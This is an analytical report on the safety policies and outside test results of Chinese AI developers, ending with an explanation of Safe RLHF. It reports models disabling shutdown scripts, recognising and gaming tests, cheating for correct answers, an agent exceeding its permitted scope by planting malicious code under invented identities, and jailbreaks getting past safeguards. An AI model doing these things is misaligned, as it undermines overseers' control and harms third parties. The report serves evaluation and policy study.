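DeepSeek also let its committee decide whether to upload model weights, a step that Chinese registration rules do not regulate. If the committee delays or rejects a model that the company could have sold or given away, that will be much better evidence of its independence than its list of members.

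### How European the policy is

No source connects DeepSeek's policy to the EU's Code of Practice, so any link is an inference. Their lists of risks are almost the same, except that the Code includes radiological and nuclear harm as well as chemical and biological harm. But the Shanghai framework's red lines cover similar risks, and DeepSeek refers to that framework, so it is the simpler explanation for DeepSeek's list.

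The policy's wording looks more European. DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" in the broad European sense, not the narrower Shanghai one. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site, the policy traces these risks to "high-impact dual-use capabilities", and the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities". The drafters probably took their categories from Shanghai and some of their vocabulary from the EU. Using EU terms has no downside for DeepSeek, and it would help if the European Commission ever asked how the company meets its duties.

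### ByteDance's safety department

ByteDance has published more about its staff than about its rules for releasing models. In October 2026, its model-development unit, Seed, created the Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness department, which has a clearer safety remit than the company's "AI data and safety" department. According to The Paper, a state-backed newspaper cited in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, no other frontier AI laboratory in China had such a department.

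The department is meant to make agents safer and prevent models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to an internal email, it will write specifications for how models should behave, develop safety tests and alignment training, and monitor risks. It will also work with outside researchers and evaluators. This work goes well beyond the content tests a chatbot must pass before registration.

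According to the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Yan Lin, who previously led alignment work on ByteDance's Doubao models, runs the department and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the company's most senior executive for large models. Yan can therefore take warnings to someone able to act on them, but Wu is responsible for both safety and the models' success. The department's announced remit doesn't include the power to block a launch.

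Caixin also explains that in a product such as the Doubao chatbot, alignment affects whether answers comply with the rules, how good they are and what values they express. Some of the department's work may therefore be about content safety, but outsiders will have to see its research to know how much.

ByteDance plans to hire ten AI safety researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. They would join existing staff, but ten is a modest number for a company of its size. Computing power could matter more. In a recruitment post, Seed promised the team resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). If this means a comparable amount in total, ByteDance would divert a lot of computing power from training its next model. It would divert much less if the promise means only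 that safety researchers can use the same systems.

Seed justifies the investment on commercial grounds, saying that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. That is plausible for agents, since few businesses would give one access to their files and payments if it regularly ignored instructions. This motive gives ByteDance a lasting reason to fund research on reliability, but a weaker one to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers.

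### What the release decisions cost

Release decisions are a better test of a company's priorities because it can lose users by holding something back. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites steps by several Chinese companies as signs that they are taking safety more seriously. Some of those steps would probably hurt a company's business much more than others.

Zhipu carried out security reviews before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. While the weights were unavailable, researchers couldn't modify the model and businesses couldn't run it on their own computers, so some of them may have turned to a competitor. But the delay could even have increased Zhipu's revenue, because anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to use Zhipu's service. Once an open-weight model comes out, other hosting companies can immediately sell access to it, often at a lower price.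 A delay postpones that competition, and calling a model too capable for immediate release is also good advertising.

The staged release is moderate evidence that Zhipu takes misuse seriously, partly because it came before the Chinese regulator's September warning. The evidence would be stronger if Zhipu had published what the reviews found and what result would have led it to keep the weights private.

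Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it, so the change probably made the model less useful to some honest programmers and security companies. Weaker ability is a disadvantage for as long as people use the model, whereas a delay ends after a few weeks. Moonshot had signed neither set of commitments, so it was not keeping an earlier promise.

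How Moonshot imposed the curbs matters as much as the decision to impose them, because filtering the training data would remain more effective than trained refusals after the weights were released. Official concern may also have been a motive. Concordia AI reported the curbs on 29 October, about six weeks after China's minister of state security warned that AI could endanger critical infrastructure. By then, Chinese companies had more reason to expect questions from officials about cyber offence than about any other frontier risk.

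Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping that version closed is weak evidence of a safety motive, because Alibaba sells cloud computing and earns more when customers have to use its best model on its servers. It still gives away smaller models, and TechNode listed the opening of Qwen4-35B-A3B among its latest stories on 4 December. Giving away small models to attract developers and charging for the best one would make sense even if none of the models were dangerous.

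Tencent restricted nothing but disclosed more, publishing an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Hy4 model. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. Publishing it took staff time and meant Tencent could no longer keep unflattering results to itself. DeepSeek took a similar risk when it commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), because it had agreed the payment in advance and could not change the findings.

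None of these measures appears to have required as large a sacrifice as delaying a whole generation of models. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. A Chinese company with fewer chips and a smaller lead would probably lose even more from such a delay. Among the Chinese companies, Moonshot made the clearest sacrifice, because its measure made the product worse at something customers might want. DeepSeek will give up little under its policy until the committee has to decide on a model that many people are waiting to download.

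### Published safety results for 31 of 857 releases

These cases are recent exceptions. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. It could match published safety-test results to 31 of these models, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

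Only nine releases (1.1%) had safety results at or before launch. Another 22 had results that appeared later, too late to inform decisions about using the model at launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the company disclosed something about safety, but no result that could be matched to the model. Thorbecke writes that 3.6% of releases "were accompanied by a published safety report", which overstates the share because most of those results came after launch.

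The low percentage partly reflects how the count works. The 857 models that nine companies released in under six years must include many small or specialised versions. If a company releases a model in six sizes and publishes tests only for the largest, it may get credit for one release out of six, even though people most need to know about the largest. The period also begins in 2021, when few developers anywhere were testing for frontier risks. A count limited to flagship models since 2024 would measure current practice more fairly, but nine timely results from nine large companies is still a poor record.

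The figures do not rule out testing of the other models. Chinese law requires developers to test public chatbots before registration, and companies rarely publish the results, so some of the 813 releases almost certainly passed a content safety test. There is also evidence of private work on more serious risks. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, relays a report from unnamed sources that DeepSeek had completed a frontier risk evaluation without publishing it. Chang and Hsiao attribute such secrecy to official caution about information on AI risks. Publishing an alarming result may attract the attention of both regulators and attackers, and companies usually face no penalty for publishing nothing.

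A company that publishes no safety tests may still run them privately, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it is concerned about safety. Private testing is even somewhat better evidence of concern than testing for publication, because it earns no praise. But outsiders can't learn from private results, check them or know whether they affected a launch.

DeepSeek was also late to disclose safety results for its earlier R1 model. It released the weights in January 2025 but did not publish a safety evaluation until that September, in a paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found the service much safer with its risk-control system switched on. These results already showed that people who downloaded R1 were getting a less safe product than people who used the website. The tests mainly covered harmful or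 discriminatory answers and ways of getting around refusals, so they are little help in judging the risk of loss of control.

A company that is open about one subject may not be open about another. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's descriptions of its training data but gives the company a score of zero for explaining how it acquires data. Chow notes in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry when DeepSeek published a document about its data and the risk of made-up answers. Regulation probably explains at least some of what the company discloses.

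The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares Chinese developers with Western ones. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu and DeepSeek each received a D, the same grade as the American companies xAI and Meta, and Alibaba received a D-. Zhipu and DeepSeek had both received an F in the July 2025 edition. The index relies heavily on what companies publish or tell the graders, so, like the SemiAnalysis count, it partly measures how much they disclose. Neither the December grades nor the count covers the steps that ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek took from October 2026 onwards.

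DeepSeek's promise to put a safety statement in every model card could improve this record more than another policy document would. If it keeps the promise, its future models will have results at launch. SemiAnalysis could repeat its count in a year to see whether the other eight companies have followed.

### The argument over open weights

DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in the same document where it limited them. It argues that open release speeds academic research and innovation, and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Hospitals, banks and governments can run a model on their own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere. They also don't depend on one supplier that might fail or cut them off, which is a concern for users in countries under American export controls.

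There is also a safety argument for open weights. Companies that defend computer networks can adapt an open model to their own systems, and independent developers can build better protections for it. Outside researchers can test the model without the developer's permission. They can also examine its internal workings, which is rarely possible with a closed model. This is a considerable advantage when a company publishes few results of its own, because others can find what it failed to report.

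The main objection to relying on inspection after an open release is that the release is permanent, so inspection works well for problems that people can fix later but badly for harm that is severe even if it happens only once.

A new model doesn't necessarily help defenders as much as attackers. Both may use it to find the same flaw in hospital software, but the attacker can exploit that flaw at once, while the hospital has to install a fix on every affected machine. The gap is wider for biological risks, because a model may help someone make a pathogen long before anyone can produce and distribute a vaccine.

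Open release has large benefits for privacy, competition and ordinary research even when a model is well behind the frontier, and such a model adds little danger if similar ones are already available. The objection to open release matters most for a model that would be the first to give everyone access to a dangerous ability. DeepSeek's tiers fit this distinction fairly well at any given moment.

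A staged release can keep many of the benefits of open release. A company could give the weights to network defenders and safety researchers some weeks before everyone else, so that they can repair flaws and report problems while the company can still cancel the public release. This works only if the company is willing to cancel. Chinese developers have commercial reasons to go ahead, because many of them win users abroad by offering free weights.

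Government policy may also affect whether companies release model weights. In late October, Concordia AI published a brief on China's new AI export controls and wrote in the headline that they were not the end of open weights. If officials later restrict which weights can leave the country, it will be harder to tell whether a company is holding back a model because of safety concerns or to comply with an export rule.

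## What tests by other organisations show

If Chinese companies act on their safety promises, their newer models should be harder to misuse and easier to control than their older ones. Outsiders can check this without the developer's permission, because anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models or pay to use them. In 2026, research groups, foreign governments and an American competitor all tested Chinese models, and DeepSeek commissioned a test of its own.

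### DeepSeek's commissioned assessment

About a week before DeepSeek published its risk policy, Concordia AI released its assessment of V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's flagship model. It compared the model with the April version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with and without added guardrails.

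V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and best open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit a software flaw but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology it beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia AI warned that it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work they would otherwise lack the knowledge to do. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's, and it more often avoided persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less often than the other models.

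The safeguards did much worse. Concordia AI tested them with adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to get round a model's refusals and adjusts the attempt after each failure. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but people who run the downloaded weights don't get these guardrails.

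DeepSeek's policy would put this model in its lowest tier, L1, for every risk, because a more capable open-weight model exists in each area. Weak safeguards alone don't move a model into a stricter tier, so the policy gives DeepSeek little reason to strengthen a model's safeguards when more capable open-weight models exist.

The assessment probably understates what a skilled attacker could do. Concordia AI worked only through an API, sending prompts and reading the answers, so it could not test the model by retraining it for harmful purposes, as Tse and colleagues recommend. The assessment came three months after the model's release, too late to affect the launch.

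### Shutdown tests and evaluation awareness

Concordia AI also tested whether V4 Pro would interfere with its own shutdown. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of how the model behaved as an agent. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

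This drop suggests, as Fangcun also concluded, that the model was mostly trying to finish its task. A model that put its own survival first would presumably have ignored the instruction too. Including such an instruction whenever the model works as an agent also seems like an easy precaution. But instructions didn't always work. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though the testers had told it not to interfere.

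Both testers warned that the models often recognised the tests as tests, which is called evaluation awareness. Concordia AI found a lot of it in its shutdown tests in particular. It could distort the results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the true rate of script rewriting higher than the measured rate. Or it may treat an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and do something it would not do in a customer's system.

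The measured rewriting rate combines runs in which the model recognises the test with runs in which it doesn't, and only the second kind gives much evidence about ordinary use. If the model recognises the test in 60% of runs, a measured rate of 12% is compatible with any rate from 0 to 30% in the other runs, and a measured rate of 40% with any rate from 0 to 100%. The gap between Concordia AI's two figures is more reliable than either figure alone, because both come from the same model and tests. Guardrails probably reduce the behaviour, unless they also change how often the model notices the test.

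Neo Research, a testing laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu with fictional scenarios, developed by Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80%, so the weakness is not specific to Chinese models. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

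The rise makes it harder to measure progress on loss of control. If a new model rewrites fewer shutdown scripts than the previous one, it may be better trained or better at spotting the test. Concordia AI reported that V4 Pro's safety improved substantially between April and August, but some of the improvement on loss of control could come from the model spotting tests more often. This is less of a problem for misuse tests, because a real attacker sends the model much the same text as a tester does. A model that refuses because it suspects a test will usually refuse the attacker too.

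### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which uses benchmarks and red-teaming to track the risks of misuse and loss of control over time in models from many developers. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated.

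This difference fits what the law requires of Chinese developers. The skills they need to pass the regulator's content tests also help against misuse, but no Chinese regulator had set a test for loss of control. The improvement on misuse is real, and the content rules don't require it, but companies made progress where it took them the least effort.

The platform gives each model a risk index that rises with its score for dangerous capability and falls with its score for safety. A simplified version of Concordia AI's formula would multiply the capability score by the share of safety tests that the model fails. A model with a capability score of 60 that fails 10% of the safety tests would get 6. A successor that scores 80 and fails 30% would get 24, which is four times as high, although its capability score is only a third higher.

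Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, and on 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. The index is built from test scores and doesn't estimate the probability of harm, so this rise doesn't mean that a catastrophe had become several times as likely. The index can also rise when capability grows and safeguards stay the same, so the two component scores are more informative about a developer's safety work. If the new version also changed the tests or the formula, part of the rise may come from that.

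### CAICT's ratings

The most official Chinese results come from CAICT. In July 2025 it published risk ratings for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The tests measured how safely models handle coding, so the high ratings don't mean CAICT thought those two models could cause a catastrophe.

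An institute under China's industry ministry rated 11 of 15 leading domestic models medium or worse. It was evidently willing to report bad results, but it did not name most of the models that received them. At least five of the 11 must have been Alibaba's, because the other two developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek, had only six models in the test between them. The results do not help a customer choose between two particular models, and a company with a high-risk model suffers no embarrassment that might make it fix the problem.

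Other CAICT findings mix frontier concerns with content safety. Attempts to induce harmful answers tripled the rate of harmful output in one unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025. With Ant Group, CAICT also examined the text in which DeepSeek's R1 works through a problem before answering. It found that 6% of these reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk. This finding is relevant to regulators but has little to do with whether R1 could help someone build a weapon.

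The frontier category in CAICT's February 2026 benchmark covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. Companies register for the tests voluntarily and receive certificates, so a developer that expects a poor result on deception can choose not to take part.

CAICT's first test results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect, because the industry's compulsory tests mainly check a model's text rather than its actions.

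### The same gap in an American test

American government testers found a similar gap in Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which its parent agency NIST now calls CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department and evaluates models from China and the United States. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with openly malicious hacking. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. They also gave it ten longer tasks, with no stated bad intention, in which an agent builds a working attack from a known software flaw, and it never refused.

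GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the comparison but far more than the American ones. It did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

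Some of the difference between the American and Chinese models' results comes from how CAISI tested them. It tested the safeguards of American models as the public gets them, including the companies' filters. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters, as a customer who downloads the weights might. For someone worried about misuse, this is a fair comparison, because an attacker would choose the unfiltered version. But it doesn't show that Zhipu trained its model less carefully than OpenAI did, since CAISI never tested Zhipu's own service. Zhipu had published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking.

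### Attacks on DeepSeek and Zhipu safeguards

In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that FAR.AI, an American research group, had tested the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of attack on its safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare.

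Someone had already shared one of the attacks on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4 Pro without any changes. DeepSeek had signed the AIIA's commitments, which require expert red-teaming before each release. That promise had little effect on this release, because DeepSeek either missed a published attack on its own earlier model or found that it worked and released V4 Pro anyway.

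FAR.AI and Concordia AI used different attacks and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much DeepSeek improved between April and August. Concordia AI's direct comparison of the two versions is better evidence of improvement. Fangcun also found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. FAR.AI didn't report results for the same attacks on an American model.

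Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic chose the attacks and knows its own defences, so Claude's result is weaker evidence than it would be from a neutral tester. The high rates for GLM-5.3 are more credible, because anyone with the weights can try to reproduce them.

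These test results also reduce the credit Zhipu deserves for its staged release, because simple attacks still worked on the model it eventually released. The delay may have given defenders time to prepare, but it evidently didn't lead Zhipu to build lasting safeguards.

### How dangerous the models are

Weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable. Chinese models still trailed American ones in CAISI's July assessment, but the gap was much smaller on exam questions than on practical cyber tasks. CAISI switched off the American companies' filters for these measurements so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

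| Test (scores out of 100) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

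Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 in cyber tests. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. The main exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

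Kimi K3's one success in ten suggests that it poses a threat to small, badly protected organisations once an attacker has initial access. It doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The government test may have contributed to Moonshot's decision to limit the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months later.

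By then GLM-5.3 had overtaken both. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a September assessment cited by Fasano and colleagues. In October, the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's. These three different kinds of organisation reached similar conclusions, so the evidence of danger does not come only from rival companies, which might exaggerate the risks of a Chinese model.

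GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's separate tests and cheated to reach some correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Concordia AI noticed a milder tendency to cheat in V4 Pro, which sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. It is also a small example of the behaviour that loss-of-control tests are meant to detect, because the model pursues a good score in a way the testers didn't intend.

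### What the testers have to gain

Concordia AI sells advice on AI safety, and DeepSeek paid it for the V4 Pro assessment. Concordia also co-wrote the Shanghai framework, which DeepSeek's risk policy refers to. It published guidance on open-weight models with Zhipu employees in the same month that it used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as a comparison in DeepSeek's assessment. Agreeing a fee in advance, whatever the findings, protects one report from pressure, but the assessor may still want another contract.

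Concordia AI did publish results that would be unwelcome to a client, including the 40% figure on shutdown and the collapse under attack. It also needs a reputation for independence abroad, because a company that wants to satisfy European regulators gains nothing from an evaluator they don't trust. The European AI Office selected it as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The assessment's title uses the European term "systemic risk", and the EU's Code of Practice normally expects independent evaluation. This suggests that DeepSeek also had a motive, which was to satisfy European regulators.

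DeepSeek could still decide which model to have tested and when. It chose a version that was safer than its predecessor and less capable than its main rivals. Developers will probably commission more such tests. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had Fangcun and another firm, Alice, test its Hy4 model before release. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek for its October tests, but working with developers gives it some of the same conflicts of interest that Concordia AI has.

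Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese AI safety also comes from Concordia AI's newsletter and reports. If Concordia AI tends to present Chinese efforts generously, so will articles by people with no connection to the companies. FAR.AI and the British institute are useful partly because their results don't depend on Concordia AI.

CAISI serves a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it listed their adoption and cost among their shortcomings, along with security and possible risks to American national security. Low adoption is a commercial weakness, not a danger. The politics have since become more explicit. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) first recommendation on Chinese models was to build an American alternative. The committee also warned that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that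 ordinary evaluations may miss. That is possible, but someone who accepts it could use it to dismiss any good result for a Chinese model.

CAISI's measurements deserve more trust than this context suggests. It describes its benchmarks and test settings in detail, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun the public tests on the same weights. It also publishes findings that favour Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found the model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate because it had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance. Companies can choose flattering safety tests as easily as flattering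 capability tests.

American models also misbehave in tests. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that Chinese agents deceive users, get round restrictions and conceal failures much as American ones do. In August, China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered an exercise by the British AISI. *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and found 19 actions clearly outside the permitted scope in ten of 122 runs. Two American models were responsible for all of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5 for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving it.

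The British testers had switched off some of the companies' safeguards, and both companies objected that the conditions didn't represent normal use. A Chinese developer could make the same objection to CAISI's tests of its downloaded weights, but the objection would be weaker because anyone can run those weights without filters. Zhang doesn't name the other five models, so readers can't tell from the article whether Chinese models would have behaved any better.

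## Alignment research at Peking University

In 2026, outside testers repeatedly got past the safeguards of Chinese models. Researchers at Peking University have studied how developers can train such safeguards into a model and why they are so easy to remove. Yaodong Yang leads the main group there. In 2025, Concordia AI described Yang as one of the most active Chinese AI safety researchers of recent years.

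### The group and its partners

The group became known for work from 2023 that borrowed from safe reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error while staying within set limits. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, lists it among the country's 11 key safety research groups. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who had guided at least three papers on frontier safety in about a year, so inclusion indicates steady output but not necessarily influence.

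Author lists suggest that the group is fairly small. Eight people wrote its best-known paper. *AI Deception* (2025), a long survey that the group led, names 13 project members and contributors at Peking University, including Yang. The university is public, so the state presumably pays for much of the work. Some of it is expensive, such as the 2023 research, for which the group used about 70 annotators at an estimated average wage of $7 to $9 an hour.

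The survey's list of contributors also shows some of the group's connections. It includes three Alibaba employees, one from Tencent and one from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Three of the survey's senior advisers, Tiejun Huang, Zhongyuan Wang and Hongjiang Zhang, have led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Two contributors work for Concordia AI, so Concordia's praise of Yang is not fully independent. Employees can contribute to a survey without their employer using any of the research, so the list is weak evidence about what Alibaba and Tencent do with their own models.

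### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers usually begin alignment by training a model to copy good example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model answers questions and people's judgements guide its further training.

The model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the better one in each pair. The developer then trains a separate *reward model* to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *R*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)). This chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A is one point ahead.

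In the last step, the language model answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also penalises the language model for differing too much from its original version, because it could otherwise learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Annotators have to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness in a single choice between two answers. For example, if someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, one answer might explain how to distract the staff and the other might refuse. The first is more helpful, but the second is less harmful. Some annotators will prefer the first and others the second, so the reward model is trained on inconsistent choices.

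### Safe RLHF puts a price on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harmlessness. Their annotators first marked each answer to a question as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers on each criterion independently. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model is meant to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

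The goal is to make the language model as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Let J_R be the model's expected reward and J_C its expected cost, measured from the limit, so that J_C is positive when the model is too harmful. The developer wants to maximise J_R while J_C stays at or below zero. A standard method from mathematics, named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange, turns this into a single problem:

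minimise over the model, and maximise over λ ≥ 0, the quantity −J_R + λ·J_C

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises harm. When the model exceeds the harm limit, the maximising step raises λ, and the model can then gain more by reducing harm than by being more helpful. When the model is under the limit, λ falls, and training concentrates on helpfulness again. Training alternates between updating the model and updating λ.

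Suppose a model can give one of two answers to a question. Answer A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while answer B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Training favours the answer with the higher value of reward minus λ times cost, which is 3 − 2λ for A and 2 + λ for B. It therefore favours A when λ is below 1/3 and B when λ is above 1/3. At λ = 0.1, A scores 2.8 and B scores 2.1. At λ = 1, A scores 1 and B scores 3.

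The same example shows a weakness. If the model gives answer A with probability *p*, its expected cost is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, so a limit of zero allows *p* to be as high as 1/3. Because A is the more helpful answer, the best solution within the limit gives this harmful answer a third of the time.

Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every answer, but this was hard to do with reinforcement learning, so they settled for a limit on the average. A developer can partly make up for this by setting a stricter limit. In the example, a limit of −1 rules out answer A, and the researchers used a limit of −3 in their second and third rounds of training. Limiting the average is still a poor way to control the most severe risks, because although occasional rudeness from a chatbot may be acceptable, one useful answer about making a pathogen could be enough for a disaster.

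### Three rounds on a small model

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA. In each of three rounds, they collected answers, labelled them, trained new reward and cost models, and adjusted the language model. From the second round onwards, researchers also attacked the model with prompts and, when a prompt exposed a new weakness, added it to the training questions.

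Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the test questions harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The model also became more helpful, so it did not achieve this simply by refusing everything. In human comparisons, it gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, it would beat the original model about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

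The researchers also compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on harmfulness during training, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The middle values of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged this comparison, so the results depend on that model's preferences.

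Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the annotators somewhat more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

These are good results for a small research team, but Alpaca was an easy model to improve because more than half of its answers were harmful at the start. The group wrote its own test questions, some of which came from the same attack sessions as the training data. The experiment tested only single questions and answers, but a user who wants dangerous help can spread a request over a long conversation.

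The cost model also makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds misclassified about 14% of test answers. The limit applies to harm as the cost model measures it. Annotators without scientific training can recognise an insult but may miss the step that makes a laboratory protocol dangerous, and the cost model would then learn the same error from their labels.

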